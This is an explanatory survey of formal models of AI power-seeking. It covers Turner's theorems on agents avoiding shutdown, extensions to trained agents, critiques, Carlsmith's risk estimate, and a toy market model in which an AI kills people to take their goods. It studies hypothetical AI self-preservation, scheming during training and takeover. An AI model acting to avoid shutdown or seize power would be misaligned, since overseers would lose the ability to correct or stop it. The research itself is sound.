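The general theorem is weaker than this example, because "extracts something" could mean putting one solar panel in a desert. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips nearly everything because burning a bit takes no resources and there is always a use for more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that the Earth is similar enough, since an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. They also pointed out that richer resources elsewhere would not protect people, because the agent could take both. It would leave people alone only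 if taking their resources used up more than it gained. By the same reasoning, it would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force would.

Much of this depends on how the model represents the agent. The agent can work out the consequences of every plan. Because it stands outside the universe it acts on, the model deals only crudely with its survival. Other agents appear only as parts of a region whose behaviour the agent can predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the model to illustrate how specific the assumptions behind such theorems can be. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves wrote that the theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

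Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was surprised that anyone had proved instrumental convergence even in a toy model. Turner wrote in *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* about this surprise and about becoming slightly more worried about existential risk from AI.

### Power as the ability to achieve goals

Turner was also working on side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a factory robot that has a badly specified reward and breaks expensive equipment. Its designers can correct the reward afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. Turner's remedy was to penalise an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In simple simulated worlds, this made agents more careful even when the other goals were random. An agent that can still achieve random goals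 can probably still achieve the goal its designers should have given it.

Turner and colleagues used the same idea to define power. They were responding in part to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who had argued in 2019 that AI had no survival instinct because it had never needed to evolve. Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent without that instinct would still avoid being switched off.

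For a reward function R, let V\*(s) be the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state s onwards. The power of a state is an average over reward functions:

POWER(s, d) = (1 − d)/d × the average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. Multiplying by (1 − d)/d, where d is the discount factor, puts the result on the same scale as a single reward, so a reward of r at every future step counts as r. Otherwise, power would grow without limit as d approached 1.

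An agent stands in a hallway with two doors. One leads to a state called Off, which it can never leave. The other leads to a lobby with doors to rooms A, B and C, and the agent stays for ever in whichever room it enters. Every state has an independent random reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The power of Off is 1/2, the average reward of one state. This is the lowest power possible, because the agent has only one future. From the lobby the agent can choose the best of three rooms, so the lobby's power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. A fourth room would raise it to 4/5.

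Delay reduces power. A corridor that leads only to the lobby has a power of (1 − d) × 1/2 + d × 3/4, or 0.725 at d = 0.9.

### What "most reward functions" means

Now suppose the agent is so patient that only the state where it ends up matters. It should choose Off only if Off has the highest reward of the four possible end states. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4. With n rooms instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten rooms and 99.9% for a thousand.

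Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind in the first version of their paper, posted in 2019. In a small grid world from a standard textbook, 10 out of 11 reward functions made it optimal for a sufficiently patient agent to avoid a given end state. If that state represents shutdown, and the agent will be shut down unless it takes steps to prevent it, then taking those steps is optimal for the same 10 out of 11, however complicated the steps are.

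But people do not choose a reward function by drawing an independent number for every state. Turner and colleagues admitted that they could not prove much of interest without this assumption, because a tailored distribution could favour any part of the environment. The version they published in 2021 replaced the assumption with orbits.

The argument can start from any reward function, such as one that assigns 9 to Off, 5 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. A patient agent with these rewards would switch itself off. The same four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, which together make up the orbit of the reward function. (Strictly, the orbit also reassigns the rewards of the hallway and the lobby, but this doesn't change the proportions.) Off gets the 9 in six of the 24 cases. In the other 18, or 3/4, the agent avoids shutdown. This is the same fraction as before, but it doesn't depend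 on any assumption about how likely each reward function is.

"Most" has a precise and rather weak meaning here. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second, so an exact tie satisfies the definition. Turner and colleagues applied the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions by relabelling the states in the distribution.

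In a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner showed how to raise this bound above one half. If a reward function makes Off strictly best, swapping the reward of Off with that of A, B or C gives a member of the same orbit that makes staying on best. No two of these swaps give the same result, since each puts the highest reward in a different room. So for every member that makes shutdown best, at least three make staying on best. In general, if one action leaves the agent n times as many options as another, the first action is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit.

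### The theorems

The general proofs work by counting visits. For each policy, Turner and colleagues list how often the agent will visit each state, counting a visit t steps from now as d^t. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding the results gives the total reward. Let F(s) be the set of all lists the agent can produce starting from state s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every list in F(s′) into a list in F(s). The theorems depend on this symmetry, which means that anything the agent can do from s′ has a counterpart it can do from s.

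Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options, in this sense, has at least as much power for most reward functions. In symbols, for any discount factor d:

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, d) ≥most POWER(s′, d)

They also proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose action a leads to state s and action a′ leads to state s′, and the agent can't reach the states beyond these two actions in any other way. Then:

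If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

The match has to be exact, including its timing. An agent that enters Off stays there, while one that enters the lobby spends one step there and the rest in a room. Swapping names cannot make these two histories match. If the agent could also stay in the lobby forever, swapping "Off" with "lobby" would produce a match.

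Another theorem avoids this difficulty for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, because one step in a lobby doesn't affect such an average. Let E and E′ be two separate sets of end states. Then:

If E contains a copy of E′, then P(ending in E is optimal) ≥most P(ending in E′ is optimal)

Here {A, B, C} contains a copy of {Off}, so optimal policies tend to avoid Off. The theorem also covers agents that end up cycling through states instead of staying in one.

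An optimal policy does not always seek power. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. The northern state gives access to all the end states that the north-eastern one does, and more, but north-east is the better route to those they share. Because of such cases, Turner and colleagues had to prove separately that an action increases power and that it tends to be optimal.

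### Changing one assumption at a time

Whether avoiding shutdown is optimal depends heavily on how patient the agent is. Suppose that avoiding Off takes ten extra steps without reward, after which the agent can choose the best of the three rooms. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 0.75 × d^10. This is 74% at d = 0.999, but only 26% at d = 0.9. The claim that preventing shutdown is worthwhile, however complicated it is, therefore holds only for agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

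Designers can also favour shutdown deliberately. If they add 0.5 to the reward for Off, a patient agent avoids Off with probability 27% instead of 75%. If they add 1, the agent never avoids it. The theorem about orbits remains true, because three quarters of the relabellings put the bonus on A, B or C, but the designers chose to put it on Off rather than picking a relabelling at random.

The count also assumes that the differences between the rooms matter to the agent. If A, B and C always have the same reward, they act as a single option and the probability falls to 1/2. The result reverses if the agent has more distinct options when off than when on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains nine end states with independent rewards,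 the agent avoids it with probability 3/12, or 1/4. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would value all these states alike, but in that case we can predict little about what the agent will do by counting states.

Agents that choose badly need not follow this pattern. One that picks a door at random enters Off half the time, however many rooms lie beyond the lobby. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can go left, where it can easily reach either of two end states, or right, where there are three end states but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If the rewards were independent and identically distributed, an optimal agent would go right with probability 3/5. A realistic learner would never find those two actions, so it would in effect have two end states to choose from on the left and one on the right, and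 would go left with probability 2/3.

In practice, designers can't express every reward function in an orbit. They usually build rewards from measurable features, such as the number of boxes a robot delivers. Suppose the robot delivers five boxes in room A, three in B, one in C and none when it is off. If it gains reward for each delivery, it always avoids shutdown, rather than doing so for only three quarters of the reward functions in the orbit. If it loses reward for each delivery, it always shuts itself down. Turner and colleagues expected useful tasks to resemble the first case, because an agent rewarded for cleaning rooms or making coffee can't earn any more once someone has deactivated it. This argument is more persuasive than counting reward functions, but it depends on the tasks people give AI systems rather than on the symmetry of the environment.

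The result can even vanish for perfectly patient, optimal agents if their goals concern whole histories and not just states. Suppose an agent controls a lamp and can begin by pressing a button that disconnects it for good. Either way, it then sends two commands, each "red" or "green". If it is connected, the lamp shows each colour in turn and stays on the last. If not, the lamp stays dark. Give every distinguishable outcome an independent value from the same distribution:

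| What the goal is about | Outcomes if disconnected | Outcomes if connected | Probability that staying connected is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp's final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of colours | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The commands as well as the colours | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With ten commands instead of two, the probabilities are 2/3, 1,024/1,025 and 1/2. If the agent cares about the commands themselves, a disconnected agent has as many ways to be satisfied as a connected one, and the tendency to avoid disconnection disappears. So the model needs assumptions about both what goals refer to and how to count them.

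### From shutdown to catastrophe

The model consists of an agent, an environment and a goal. Unlike the off-switch game, it has no person whose wishes the agent is trying to learn. It also has no training process, so it can't be used to predict which goal an AI system would end up with or how well the system would pursue it. Other agents can appear only as fixed features of the environment, which rules out bargaining, competition and deterrence. The model has no prices, and it includes the effects of courts and other institutions only if the modeller builds them into the rules for moving between states.

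Turner and colleagues did point out one connection with economics, comparing their work to turnpike theory, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal for a growing economy. An economy that aims to have a certain stock of machines and buildings in the distant future often does best to spend most of the time until then near the path of fastest balanced growth, whatever the exact target is. As an example of the same idea, Turner and colleagues note that somebody travelling to a random point on Earth would probably begin by going to the nearest airport.

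Turnpike models specify how an economy produces goods and how fast its capital can grow, whereas the Markov decision processes that Turner and colleagues used need not contain anything like capital. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjectured that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resources, but in a universe whose rules they had designed for the purpose. Neither paper proves that an agent would need to disempower humanity to get what it wants.

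The model can't provide a date for any catastrophe because its steps have no fixed length. The figures 3/4 and 10/11 are shares of a set of reward functions, not probabilities of catastrophe. They would be probabilities only if somebody picked a reward function from the set at random. Turner's dissertation does include a personal forecast, not derived from the theorems, of a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changes course.

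Turner and colleagues drew the more limited conclusion that, since most reward functions give a patient optimal agent reasons to seek power, developers should have a specific reason to think that theirs does not. They weren't worried that developers would choose goals at random. Asking for such a reason is sensible if developers are building optimal agents, but they may not be, and Turner and colleagues cautioned that the policies real systems learn are rarely optimal. In 2023 Turner went further in a note added to *The More Power At Stake*, calling its technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment".

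## Do the theorems apply to trained systems? 2022 to 2026

Developers train neural networks rather than computing an optimal policy, and a trained network may be far from optimal and may pursue something other than the reward it received in training. From 2022, researchers tried to extend the power-seeking theorems to such systems. Critics replied that the extensions rest on implausible assumptions, or that even the original theorems give little evidence about catastrophe.

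### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. In their first example, Pac-Man can turn left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A player who maximises utility chooses death in only two of the six possible orders, the two where death is worth 10.

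Much worse players also tend to avoid death. A player who minimises utility chooses death only when death is worth 0, which is again two orders out of six. A player who picks an outcome at random survives with probability 2/3. The exception is a player who always chooses death, whatever the utilities.

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing retargetable if changing its settings, such as the utilities, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The argument behind the 2021 theorem carries over if n swaps each turn every setting that favours death into one that favours survival, and if the settings they produce are all different and all under consideration. At least n times as many settings in every orbit then favour survival as favour death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

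The theorem's conclusion depends on the condition about which settings are under consideration. If designers would use only rewards that rank shutdown highest, no swap leads to another reward they would use, so the theorem gives no conclusion about their agents.

The theorem also doesn't describe a motive. The random player usually survives because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, not because it wants to. But it must be able to choose among outcomes rather than press buttons at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

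Confusing actions with outcomes can reverse the theorem's prediction. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the rewards attach to the first action, four fifths of the ways to reshuffle them favour a different action, and the player dies. But most favour the ladder if the rewards attach to where the player ends up. So before applying the theorem to a trained agent, we have to know whether changing the rewards would reassign them among actions or among outcomes.

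For trained agents, the settings are the rewards that developers use in training. Turner and Tadepalli reasoned about what known algorithms can learn, without training any agents. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards for treasure can't redirect it to another room. A better algorithm might find a sword a few rooms away. If its agent stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave to fetch the sword.

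They speculated that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks. If so, the theorem will apply to more systems as training improves. That seems plausible, but the count still covers all possible training rewards, most of which developers would never choose.

### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered a set of goals closer to what training might produce. They assumed that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

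The set can contain goals that differ a great deal outside training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything that happened in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

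Now suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training has not fixed the rewards of the states it could reach from there, so Krakovna and Kramar swap them as in the earlier theorems. They assume that the agent collects the reward for shutdown, r_off, only once. If it carries on, it can reach a room and collect the reward r_room repeatedly. With a discount factor of d and k steps of delay before it reaches the room, the visits add up to

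V = d^k/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9 and no delay, V is 10. If r_off is 8 and r_room is 0.5, shutting down is worth 8 and carrying on is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 and carrying on is worth 80, so the agent carries on. The swap has the same effect for any room where V exceeds 1. With n such rooms, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

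The proof still depends on patience. A room ten steps away has a V of about 3.5 at d = 0.9 but only about 0.54 at d = 0.8, which is too low for the room to be used in the proof.

Part of the result comes from counting the shutdown reward only once. Suppose there is a single room, which the agent can enter immediately, with d = 0.9 and both rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent shuts down only if r_off is more than ten times r_room, which has a probability of 5%. In the 2021 model, the agent would collect the shutdown reward at every step, as it does the room's reward, and the probability would be 50%.

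The proof also requires that rewards are never negative. If the agent receives −1 for every step in the room and −2 once for shutting down, it shuts down both before and after the swap. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption, along with a finite environment and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The proof also seems to require that the agent could not have reached the new rooms during training. Otherwise, moving a large reward into one of them might make the agent's behaviour in training suboptimal, and the altered goal would no longer belong to the set.

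### What training selects

The hardest assumption to defend is that training picks a goal at random from all those compatible with it. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, attacked this style of reasoning and counted both of his own power-seeking papers as examples. His main target was an argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour.

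Turner's counterexample is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Networks trained this way generalise to new problems. If training instead picked at random among all the functions that fit the examples, the network would get a new problem right only about once in 20,000 attempts, because there are 19,999 possible sums. Training is strongly biased towards some functions, and counting functions does not account for that bias.

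Turner also thought he and others had misunderstood reward. In the usual algorithms, reward controls how strongly each update reinforces what the system just did. It doesn't follow that the trained system will seek reward, or that a theorem about optimal policies for a reward function describes what the system will do. Turner regretted that this confusion had led him to put thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems, and worried that people were using unsound arguments to press for legislation in Washington.

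A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that the best-known proponents of counting arguments don't endorse counting functions. One alternative is to count settings of the network's parameters, since some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Turner answered that nobody understands those settings well enough to do the count.

The addition example is a good reason to reject the random draw as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the biases of training favour the intended goals. The addition network learned the rule its designers wanted, while the CoinRun agent learned a different one. Counting the compatible functions would not have predicted either result.

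Turner's criticism was also narrower than the title suggests. It concerned language models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback, and it explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents. Turner still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. The exclusion matters more now that developers train more models to use tools and finish long tasks.

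### How strongly random goals favour particular choices

Even if goals were random, they might not favour power very strongly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Nobody knows what Sia wants, so Gallow treats the value she places on each possible course of the world as random, independent of the others, and the same on average. If she has a single choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the better one for her, even if one is to seize a country's power stations and the other is to water a plant.

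Gallow does find biases when there are more options or a series of choices. One bias favours options that leave less to chance. Averaging over many possible results pulls an option's value towards the middle, so an option with a predictable result is more likely to be the best (and also the worst). The bias can be mild. In one illustration, three options have a 38%, 33% and 29% probability of being chosen.

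Another bias is towards keeping one's own desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between A and B, or change them so that she will choose A. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if the values she assigns to the outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best outcome has a 2/3 chance of being one of those two. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the general claim behind this example, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

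The bias closest to the power-seeking theorems is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. In any pair of prizes, each is equally likely to be the better one, but nine of the ten come after the first day, so she waits on the first day with probability 90%. Comparing complete plans two at a time would miss this, because all plans could be equally likely to be best even if nearly all of them began by acquiring resources.

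But keeping choices open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. With at most ten rounds, ten of the eleven possible plans begin with her pulling the trigger. Those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against each of them. When readers of a draft raised a case where the bias towards keeping choices open conflicts with the bias against leaving things to chance, Gallow had no idea which would be stronger.

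Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be unlikely to exterminate humanity.

That is a fair objection to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but it is less reassuring about the risk. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

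### When power is worth a risk

Tarsney replaced rewards at each step with a utility for each final outcome, and defined power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. The utilities are random but need not be independent. The only requirements on them are that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is almost certain to care about some difference between outcomes. The agent must also maximise expected utility, which Tarsney admits is a substantial assumption.

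Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can't influence them, and each has a probability of 1/3. In a strong position, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes does better in the strong position. If they are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent, the weak position is worth 0.5 and the strong one 0.7.

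The agent will therefore take some risk to gain power. If an attempt to move from the weak position to the strong one fails with probability p, and failure brings the worst outcome, the attempt is worth 0.7(1 − p). This is more than 0.5 as long as p is below about 29%. For absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, the agent would accept a risk of up to 50%. But if it could already expect 0.95 without seeking more power, it would accept a risk of only up to 5%.

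Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a probability of 1 of avoiding that outcome, instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict both agents' choices.

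Near-absolute power largely avoids this problem, since it lets an agent achieve almost anything it might want. Tarsney concludes that the theory is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they would have to give up a great deal to try or expect to do well without it. The theory is much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power carries large risks.

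One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so each has absolute power over the topping. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about AI. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could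 get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

He argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, which the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe, including Joe Carlsmith's, depend on. Even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense. Avoiding shutdown is also different from disempowering humanity. It would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try to.

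That distinction is sound, but avoiding shutdown can be dangerous even without a plan to take over. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent with an incomplete goal does lasting damage only if people can't correct it or switch it off in time. An agent that resists shutdown removes that protection.

Thorstad also objects to inferring an agent's behaviour from reshuffled versions of its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways of reassigning these numbers would make a crime the best option. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training selects a reassignment at random. He made an earlier version of the case against the theorems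 in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

Krakovna and Kramar's model partly answers this, because it includes the effect of training, but it goes back to reshuffling in situations unlike those in training. A better reply would explain why training favours dangerous goals in particular, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers one explanation. A system with far-reaching misaligned goals might behave well in training because it expects people to penalise it otherwise. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Once it noticed that training was over, it could seek power more openly. This explanation requires no random draw, but the system must have such goals before training can reinforce them, and must understand its situation well enough to act on them.

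### What trained systems have done

Thorstad describes two other cases similar to the CoinRun agent. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments by cutting them down as fast as it could. These results support Krakovna and Kramar's starting point, that success in training leaves an agent's goal partly undetermined, but they don't test the conclusion about shutdown. Training had rewarded the second agent for harvesting trees, so its harvesting, though it resembles the resource accumulation Omohundro predicted, was not a means it had found to some other goal.

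Thorstad thinks such failures become rarer and milder as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, a language model already far from the best available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

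GPT-4o's answer is some evidence against the old idea that a machine would take every instruction literally. It is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent, because GPT-4o only had to answer a question and had nothing to gain by choosing the harmful option. A system that intended to disempower people would probably have given the same answer, and Thorstad acknowledges that such a system would have reason to hide its plans.

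One model's response to shutdown can't confirm or refute the theorems, because they concern the share of a set of goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. A closer test of Krakovna and Kramar's result would start with many agents, trained separately until they behaved alike on familiar tasks. Researchers would then let each agent choose whether to shut down in an unfamiliar environment with a known number of rooms. If far fewer than n/(n + 1) of the agents avoided shutdown, even though they were patient and the other conditions held, the most likely explanation would be that training doesn't draw goals at random.

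## 2023: an economist asks where the models are

In May 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, told Russ Roberts, host of the podcast *EconTalk*, that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. As far as he could tell, some 20 years of serious discussion had not produced "a single model". The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him and links to a prediction market on whether he would agree by October that such a model existed.

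Cowen compared AI with COVID and climate change, where he said people can look at many models, judge them, and check them against data. He wanted those who believed in the idea of an AI catastrophe to publish their assumptions so that others could argue about them, instead of writing very long online essays that piled up arguments and raised anxiety. He didn't want anyone to dismiss the idea. According to the episode's description, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he summed up his long-standing demand as "traditional peer review and formal modeling".

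Taken literally, Cowen's claim was wrong. Turner and colleagues had published their power-seeking theorems at a peer-reviewed conference in 2021. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled developers who skimp on safety to win a race, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had built a model of economic growth in which society can spend money to reduce existential risk. But none of this work did everything Cowen asked for. The theorems offer a reason why an agent would seek power, but they include no dates or data. The race model assumes that a careless winner may cause a disaster, but doesn't include how it would happen. Aschenbrenner's model assumes a formula for the risk and isn't specifically about AI. The best-known attempt to cover the whole process, from building the systems to losing control of the future, was an argument in words with a probability for each step.

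### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith estimates the probability that six premises will all be true by 2070, giving each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

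| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
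| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit its abilities, monitor it, and train it not to seek power in ways they can observe. On premise 5, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People might respond to damage on that scale with recalls, laws or bans, just as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. These responses might also fail, especially if safer systems are less capable, which would put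 careful developers at a disadvantage, or if misaligned systems behave well until an opportunity arises.

As Thorstad points out, the usual case for premises 3 and 4 rests on instrumental convergence. The theorems therefore bear on Carlsmith's estimate, although he tried to avoid relying on models of utility maximisation. A reader who finds instrumental convergence unconvincing, and gives each of these premises 10%, gets a total of 0.2%. The total would be 7.9% if the reader instead changed only the probability that such systems will exist by 2070, raising it to 100%.

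### The trouble with multiplying

The multiplication is valid if each probability takes the earlier premises into account, which Carlsmith acknowledges people find difficult. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and two safeguards each fail with probability 90% if it is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each safeguard on its own has a 50% chance of failing, so a careless forecaster multiplies and gets a 25% chance that both fail. The right answer is 41%, because if the first safeguard fails, alignment is probably hard, and the second then has an 82% chance of failing.

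The number of premises can also affect the result. If a forecaster won't give any premise more than 90%, the overall probability can't exceed 53% with six premises or 28% with twelve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith replied that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with only three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He didn't think this check was worth much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

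Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. He leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

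These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the six probabilities. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives a product of 1.6%, and raising each by ten (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave about 1% and 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### Replies to the challenge

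One commenter on the forum post offered Carlsmith's argument as a model but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another thought any mathematical model would be "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knew which technologies would lead to advanced AI or what such systems would want. A third had built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deception than people are at oversight. According to that commenter, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence.

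Others thought he was asking for the wrong thing. One commenter imagined someone ten million years ago trying to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to those of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend in the data would have shown the danger. Another pointed out that physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody expects a similar model of whether a government will decide to build the bomb.

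Some researchers tried to bring Carlsmith's argument closer to what Cowen wanted. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned it into a computer model that readers could explore and extend. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as claims to compare with evidence, such as the claim that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such evidence can make a premise more or less credible, but it won't measure the overall probability of catastrophe.

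In 2024 an AI safety researcher answered Cowen with a basic economics-style model, adapted from the textbook account of a market. There are n consumers and m goods. Each consumer starts with some of every good and always prefers more, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI. Before trading begins, it chooses k = 1, which means killing everyone else and taking their goods, or k = 0, which means leaving them alone. If p is the list of prices and eᵢ is what consumer i starts with, the AI's budget is

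p·e₁ if k = 0, and p·(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) if k = 1

The model always has an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI. Suppose the AI owns 8 units of iron and 2 of wheat, people own 2 of iron and 8 of wheat, and each side's utility is the square root of the product of its iron and wheat. Without trade, each side has a utility of 4. If they trade, each can have 5 units of each good and a utility of 5. If the AI kills everyone, it gets all 10 units of each good and a utility of 10.

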